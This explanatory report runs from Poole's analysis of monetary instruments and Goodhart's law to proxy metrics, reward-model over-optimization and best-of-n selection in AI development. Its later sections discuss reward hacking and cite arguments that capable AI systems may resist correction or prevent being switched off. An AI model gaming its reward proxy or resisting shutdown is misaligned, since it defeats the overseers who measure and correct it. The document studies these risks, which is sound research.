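Sargent and Wallace's 1975 objection to a permanently fixed interest rate also depends on expectations. Suppose prices adjust freely and the central bank promises to supply whatever money people want at an interest rate of 5 percent. If all prices and wages doubled, people would need twice as much money to buy the same things, and the bank would supply it. Production and the interest rate would be unchanged, so nothing would push prices back to their old level. If the money stock were fixed instead, doubled prices would leave people short of money, and they would spend less until prices fell.

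An interest rate that responds to prices can avoid this. Let p be the price level and p* its desired value, both in logarithms, and let the bank follow the rule

i = ρ + ψ(p − p*)

where i is the interest rate, ρ is the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting expected inflation) and ψ is a positive number. With freely adjusting prices, ρ does not depend on the bank, and the market rate must equal ρ plus expected inflation. Expected inflation must therefore equal ψ(p − p*).

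If ψ = 0.5 and prices are 1 percent too high today, people must expect them to be 1.5 percent too high next period, 2.25 percent too high the period after, and so on without limit. If people rule out such runaway paths, the only price level left is p*.

This solution depends on that last assumption, which some readers may find too convenient. The mechanism is easier to believe in models where prices adjust slowly. In these models, the bank raises its interest rate by more than inflation has risen, which makes borrowing more expensive in real terms and reduces spending.

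### The American record

The Fed added a money-growth objective to its instructions in January 1970, but it still kept the federal funds rate, at which banks lend to each other overnight, within a narrow range. From 1975 Congress required it to report its goals for money growth. In Poole's view, money arguably had little influence on policy until October 1979, when the Fed changed its procedures and let interest rates move much more freely. It continued this approach until about October 1982. Inflation fell, but the country went through a severe recession. Economists disagreed afterwards about whether the Fed had been committed to its money targets or had used them as cover for an attack on inflation.

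The link between money and income then weakened. The Fed switched its emphasis from M1 to the broader M2 in the mid-1980s, but M2 became unreliable too when savers withdrew money from small fixed-term deposits after 1990.

Part of the trouble with M1 was a poor estimate of b2. In the 1970s economists thought that a 1 percent change in the interest rate (from 10 to 9.9, say) changed the demand for M1 by 0.1 to 0.2 percent. By 1994, Poole put the figure at about 0.5. Suppose the Fed reduces inflation and interest rates fall from 10 to 5 percent. People then want to hold more money relative to their incomes, by about 7 percent on the lowest of the old estimates and 35 percent on the new one. If the Fed let money grow by only 3.5 percent a year, total income in dollars could not grow for two years on the old estimate, or for ten on the new one. This convinced Poole, who had recommended gradual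 and preannounced cuts in money growth, that fixed annual targets for M1 were unlikely to work.

Poole also gave a more favourable explanation for the weaker link. Suppose income depends on money and on other influences the bank can observe. If the bank adjusts money to offset those influences perfectly, income varies only because of shocks the bank could not foresee. These shocks are unrelated to money, so the data will show no correlation between money and income even though money has a strong effect. He compared this to a car that keeps a steady 65 miles per hour through the mountains while the flow of fuel varies greatly. He thought better policy was the most important reason the correlation had become so small after 1982.

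This can't explain the British failures, since policy in 1972 and 1973 was poor and Hacche's equations already allowed for changes in income and interest rates. But it does make choosing an instrument harder. Poole pointed out that the most informative evidence comes from periods of bad policy, when instruments and goals are still correlated. According to the Lucas critique, however, relationships from those periods may not hold once policy improves.

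Poole complained in 1994 that the federal funds rate had won out over money "by default", because economists had spent years documenting the defects of money and had hardly studied the interest rate as a target. His 1970 analysis required comparing the two, so evidence against money was not enough to justify choosing the interest rate. He did acknowledge that the Fed had performed very well since 1982 while setting the interest rate. The Fed and most other large central banks still use a short-term interest rate as their main instrument and adjust it as news about the economy arrives.

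### Could a central bank control the quantity of money?

Some economists argue that central banks never had a real choice between money and the interest rate, because the money stock results from what borrowers and banks do and the central bank can't set it. When a bank makes a loan, it credits the borrower's account, which creates new money. In Britain, many companies had agreed overdrafts that they could draw on whenever they liked, so even the lending bank did not decide how fast its loans grew. A central bank that wants to hold a short-term interest rate steady also has to supply whatever cash the banks need.

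Poole's model already includes this situation as its interest-rate policy. Money responds to demand under such a policy, but the bank may still be able to control it by moving the rate. Whether this is practical depends on how far and how quickly the rate would have to move. Goodhart advised in 1971 that close control within a quarter would require "really violent" changes in interest rates, but that reasonable control over a longer period was possible. Poole likewise thought the Fed could control money growth accurately enough through the funds rate if it was willing to change the rate substantially over several months.

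The objection is much stronger for British M3. One of the Bank's main tools was to require banks to place special deposits with it, which was supposed to leave them short of funds. Banks responded by offering higher interest rates on deposits, which made round trips more profitable and increased M3 further. M3 was not an instrument by Poole's test, which is that an instrument's control errors should be small relative to those of the goal.

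### Does a credible goal solve the problem?

In a comment on Poole's retrospective paper, Jerry Jordan, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, argued that Goodhart's law matters only if monetary policy lacks a clear and credible objective. He reasoned that traders watch a central bank's target to guess what the bank will do next, and their changed behaviour then distorts the target. If everyone believes the bank will keep prices stable, they have little reason to care which variable it uses to do so.

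This is plausible for distortions that come from guessing the central bank's next move, but British banks also bid for deposits to gain market share, and confidence in low inflation would not have removed that motive. Similarly, M2 became unreliable in the United States in the early 1990s, after about a decade of fairly moderate inflation, partly because banks had changed how they competed for small deposits. The Fed could stop relying on M2 without losing control of inflation, which supports Jordan's view that the choice of target matters less when the goal is credible. However, the Fed still had to notice that M2 had become unreliable, and it needed other evidence about the economy to replace it.

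## What carries over to choosing a proxy

A central bank that can't see income in time has to act on something else. Schools, employers and the developers of AI systems often have the same difficulty. What they care about is late, expensive or impossible to measure, so they act on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The parts of Poole's model correspond to parts of this problem:

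| Poole's model | Choosing a proxy |
|---|---|
| National income, observed late | The true objective |
| The interest rate and the money stock | Candidate proxies |
| Spending shocks and money-demand shocks | The ways each proxy comes apart from the objective |
| Slopes | How strongly each proxy responds to the objective |
| The combination policy | A weighted mix of proxies |

This mapping appears to have no published source and is this report's own.

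### Picking the best of 100

Suppose an employer wants to hire one of 100 applicants. Each applicant's value to the firm is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, but the employer can't observe it. A written test measures it with an independent normal error of variance 1, and an interview measures it with an error of variance 4.

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If the employer hires the top scorer, the expected true value is 2.51 times the correlation between the score and true value. That correlation is 1/√(1 + σ²), where σ² is the error variance. The expected value is 1.77 with the written test and 1.12 with the interview. Weighting the two by precision (the inverse of the error variance) gives the test 80 percent of the weight and the interview 20 percent, which lowers the error variance to 0.8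 and raises the expected value to 1.87.

As with Poole's combination policy, the gain depends on getting the weights roughly right. Equal weights give 1.67, which is worse than ignoring the interview, and swapping the two weights gives 1.32.

The size of the error doesn't determine the choice here either. Suppose the interview score rose by 3 points for each unit of true value, while its error variance stayed at 4. Its correlation with true value would be 0.83 and the expected value 2.09, so the interview would beat the written test even though its error is larger.

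### Learning the weights from past experiments

Technology companies face this choice when they test product changes on random groups of users. They care about long-term outcomes, such as whether people keep using the product, but these respond slowly and are noisy. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in an experiment and the true effect on the long-term outcome. This equals

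ρ/√(1 + noise variance/signal variance)

where ρ is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome, and the signal variance measures how much the true effects on the proxy vary between experiments.

The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose one metric has ρ = 0.9 and a noise variance eight times its signal variance, while another has ρ = 0.5 and a noise variance a quarter of its signal variance. The first metric's quality is 0.30 and the second's is 0.45. In an experiment with 100 times as many users, the noise variances fall by a factor of 100, and the first metric becomes the better proxy, with a quality of 0.87 compared with 0.50.

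Tripuraneni and colleagues applied the idea to 307 experiments on a recommendation system. They estimated how the true effects varied together, then chose weights for three short-term metrics based on the size of each experiment. On held-out experiments, their mixture had a quality of 0.302, against 0.279 for an earlier weighting method and 0.258 for the best single metric. It also came first on a measure of how often the proxy and the long-term outcome lead to the same decision. This is a fairer test because the method doesn't directly maximize it.

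In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) studied a Netflix program whose goal, plays, could be observed during the experiment, but effects on it were measured imprecisely. Clicks, the proxy, were about six times more sensitive. Using 15 tests, Chou estimated that the best blend for a median-sized experiment (about 5 million users per group) put 52 percent of the weight on clicks. At 25 million users, the best blend put about 90 percent on plays. In Chou's simulations, relying on the proxy alone produced more false positives as experiments grew, because a large experiment can detect an effect on clicks even when there is no effect on plays.

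Both methods assume that future experiments will resemble past ones. This assumption may fail once engineers know the proxy and start designing features to raise it, which is another instance of the Lucas critique.

### Steering and maximizing

The central bank in Poole's analysis aims for a particular level of income, whereas someone who maximizes a proxy always prefers a higher score and so ends up with options with unusually high scores.

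In the hiring example, the winner's written test score averages 3.55, but the winner's true value averages only 1.77, and the other half of the score is luck. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this the regressional form of Goodhart's law. In their simple model, the proxy is the goal plus normal noise, which closely resembles Poole's shocks. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of artificial agents, describes this form as seemingly the easiest to beat, because Bayesian estimation can correct for it. Here the employer halves each score, which removes the overestimate but leaves the same applicant on top.

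Manheim and Garrabrant describe three other mechanisms, which Poole's equations leave out:

- In the extremal form, the relationship between proxy and goal is different at extreme values. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its design allows. Poole's equations are straight lines at every level of income and interest rates.
- In the causal form, the intervention itself breaks the relationship. A teacher who alters grades raises the measure without teaching anybody anything. The coefficients in Poole's model stay fixed whatever the bank does.
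- In the adversarial form, other people with their own goals exploit the proxy. In the possibly apocryphal story of the cobra bounty in colonial India, people bred cobras to collect the reward. Nobody in Poole's model tries to influence the bank's decision.

### Why the tails of the errors matter

Even independent errors that average zero can defeat strong selection if very large errors are common enough. Suppose half of all options are good (true value 1) and half are bad (true value 0), and each score is the true value plus an error. The table gives the chance that an option is good, given its score, for three types of error:

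| Error distribution | Score 2 | Score 5 | Score 20 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 82% | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 55% | 51% |

A bad option needs an error one unit larger than a good option does to reach the same score. With normal errors, the larger error becomes less likely relative to the smaller one as the score rises. With Laplace errors, the larger error is always 2.7 times less likely. With Student's t errors, which have heavy tails, an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so an extreme score barely helps distinguish a good option from a bad one.

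*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay on optimizing flawed measurements, gives a more general version for a goal measured with independent error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal has sufficiently lighter tails, the goal's expected value falls back to its average without selection as selection becomes extreme. If the error's tails are lighter than exponential, selection continues to raise the goal's expected value. With either kind of independent error, selection is never worse on average than picking at random.

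Dependence removes that guarantee. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers normally distributed scores that are higher on average for correct answers but vary more for wrong ones. As the number of candidates n grows, the best wrong answer eventually overtakes the best correct one, at roughly

n* = exp[(μc − μw)²/(2(σw − σc)²)]

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If the means are 1 apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, this happens at about 7 candidates. If they are 1 and 1.25, it takes about 3,000.

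The best proxy can therefore depend on how hard someone intends to optimize it, a factor with no counterpart in Poole's condition. The proxy with the higher overall correlation may be the worse choice for picking one option in a million.

### Experiments on learned reward models

Developers of language models often train a reward model to predict how people would judge an answer, then use its score as a proxy for quality. They can generate n answers and keep the highest-scoring one (best-of-n), or use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely.

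In 2022, OpenAI described how it tracked the true objective during both processes. It measured optimization by how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original model's, in units called nats. For best-of-n, this is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 nats for the best of 100. In tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective started to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers to move the distribution that far. OpenAI cautioned that nats from the two methods aren't equivalent, so 60,000 is not a safe limit for best-of-n.

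More recent experiments suggest that best-of-n often works well with a modest number of candidates. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 256 answers to each problem in two sets of mathematics questions, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models saw both question and answer, accuracy never clearly fell as the number of candidates grew. When they saw only the answer, accuracy with one of them peaked at 4 candidates on the harder set and was about 6 percentage points lower at 256. This drop disappeared when a placeholder replaced the missing question, so an unfamiliar input format may have caused it. In a separate public dataset with 32 answers per question, failures were rare and occurred only in code generation.

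These results are weak evidence about larger budgets. Choosing the best of n depends mostly on the top 1/n of scores, so a defect in the top 0.1 percent barely affects the result until n approaches 1,000. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, when errors followed a Student's t distribution with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, selection always got worse within 512 candidates. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still improving at 512, although in theory it must eventually fail.

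### Does averaging several reward models help?

Averaging helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for the error variance of an average of J models, each with error variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between their errors:

σ²[1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

In the hiring example, ten written tests with independent errors would raise the expected value of the best of 100 from 1.77 to 2.39. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, ten tests would raise it to only 2.01, and infinitely many would raise it to 2.05. Afrin and Shihab review earlier experiments that showed a similar pattern. Ensembles often reduced over-optimization, especially when the models already differed before reward training, but all members shared some flaws.

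Disagreement between the models can't reveal an error they all share. If they all overrate long answers by the same amount, they agree, and their scores look the same as they would if long answers were better. Afrin and Shihab prove that developers can't distinguish these two cases from the scores alone, so they need outside evidence of quality. A single stronger judge is not quite enough, because its random errors look like an error shared by all the models.

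Averaging also doesn't remove heavy tails, because the average of any finite number of power-law errors still has a power-law tail. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggested that enough truly independent evaluations would smooth the tails out, but they would only make extreme errors rarer, which postpones the failure.

### Fitting a rule that expects manipulation

Almost half a century after stating his law, Charles Goodhart coauthored a model of people who game a prediction formula. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) suppose that a statistician publishes a formula estimated from past data that nobody had manipulated. People then alter their own data to get a more favorable prediction, at a cost that the statistician knows.

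Suppose each unit of a characteristic x raises the predicted outcome by 2, and altering x by a costs 2a². People gain 2a from this, so they choose a = 0.5 and raise their prediction by 1. Since everybody does this, the statistician can subtract 1 from all predictions and recover the accuracy of the original formula. If the cost depends on the percentage change in x, people with a high x alter it by more, and the statistician has to reduce the coefficient instead. With comparable numbers, it falls from 2 to about 1.46. People then overstate x by 37 percent, so the coefficient times the reported x is again 2 times the true x.

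The general method is to work out how people would respond to each candidate formula, alter the past data accordingly, and choose the formula that predicts best on the altered data. This directly answers the Lucas critique, because it evaluates each formula using the behaviour that formula would produce.

However, the correction requires knowing how costly manipulation is. It may not be possible to learn this from past data, just as the Bank of England could not use past data to predict how its 1971 reform would affect deposits. Even in Hennessy and Goodhart's own model, the correction only partly succeeds, because people still spend resources on manipulation that gains them nothing. Averaging different formulas reduces this waste. If two formulas rely on entirely different characteristics and are equally costly to game, averaging them halves the waste.

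### How far to push a proxy

A proxy can also fail without any noise if it leaves out something that competes for the same resources. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives an example with two goods, happiness x and beauty y, whose total is the true objective. Resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither can be negative. Maximizing happiness alone leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. The total therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 for a society that starts with 3 of each good, but rises slightly, from 4, for one that starts with 2 of each.

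Neth uses this example against an earlier theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which guarantees harm only if the neglected good can fall far enough. Neth's alternative condition is that some neglected good is now above its minimum, and that every outcome with that good at its minimum is worse than the present. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. Only the first society meets this condition.

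In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw the stronger conclusion that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization, such as stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity. They argue that developers can't fully specify what they want, that training never achieves the specified objective exactly, and that nobody can tell in advance where further optimization becomes harmful. Without a limit, they expect increasingly capable systems to resist correction and humans to lose control of them.

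The argument is weakest where it moves from an unavoidable gap between proxy and goal to a harmful one. Maier and colleagues call a harmful gap a plausible default, but in the theory they cite, whether the gap is harmful depends on its tails, which they say are unknowable. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) partly addresses this for best-of-n. It finds that for a class of heavy-tailed rewards that excludes power laws, the expected reward can grow no faster than a power of log n. That rules out the most severe runaway scores, but true quality could still fall back to its average. Without knowing where the proxy breaks down, nobody can be sure that a limit on optimization is below that point.

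Neth considers a more flexible remedy, which is to optimize until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether the true objective is rising or falling. Developers can often find that out quickly for tasks with checkable answers. Poole's bank could not, and a developer concerned with the long-term effect of an AI system may not be able to either. Neth adds that the remedy also fails if the system prevents people from switching it off.

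### When the chooser has other aims

Poole assumed that the central bank wants what the public wants. Cutsinger's *Monetary Rules Without Romance* drops that assumption. In its model, unexpected money growth raises output for a while, and a bank under political pressure may want to use this. The public watches the money supply and tries to work out whether a change reflects a new aim or a control error. The noisier the instrument, the longer this takes. A bank that wants to hide its aims may therefore choose a noisy instrument that a well-meaning bank would reject.

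If money supply and money demand respond equally to the interest rate and have equally variable disturbances, control errors have half the variance when a central bank steers by bank reserves rather than by the rate. A central bank that wants to be understood would choose reserves, and one that wants to hide its aims might choose the rate. Cutsinger doesn't show that any central bank has chosen the rate for that reason. But the same incentive could affect anyone who picks the measure others will judge them by, including a company choosing how to evaluate its own AI system.

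A law could prescribe the instrument. Cutsinger acknowledges that this has a drawback too, because it would stop a well-meaning bank from switching when another instrument became better.
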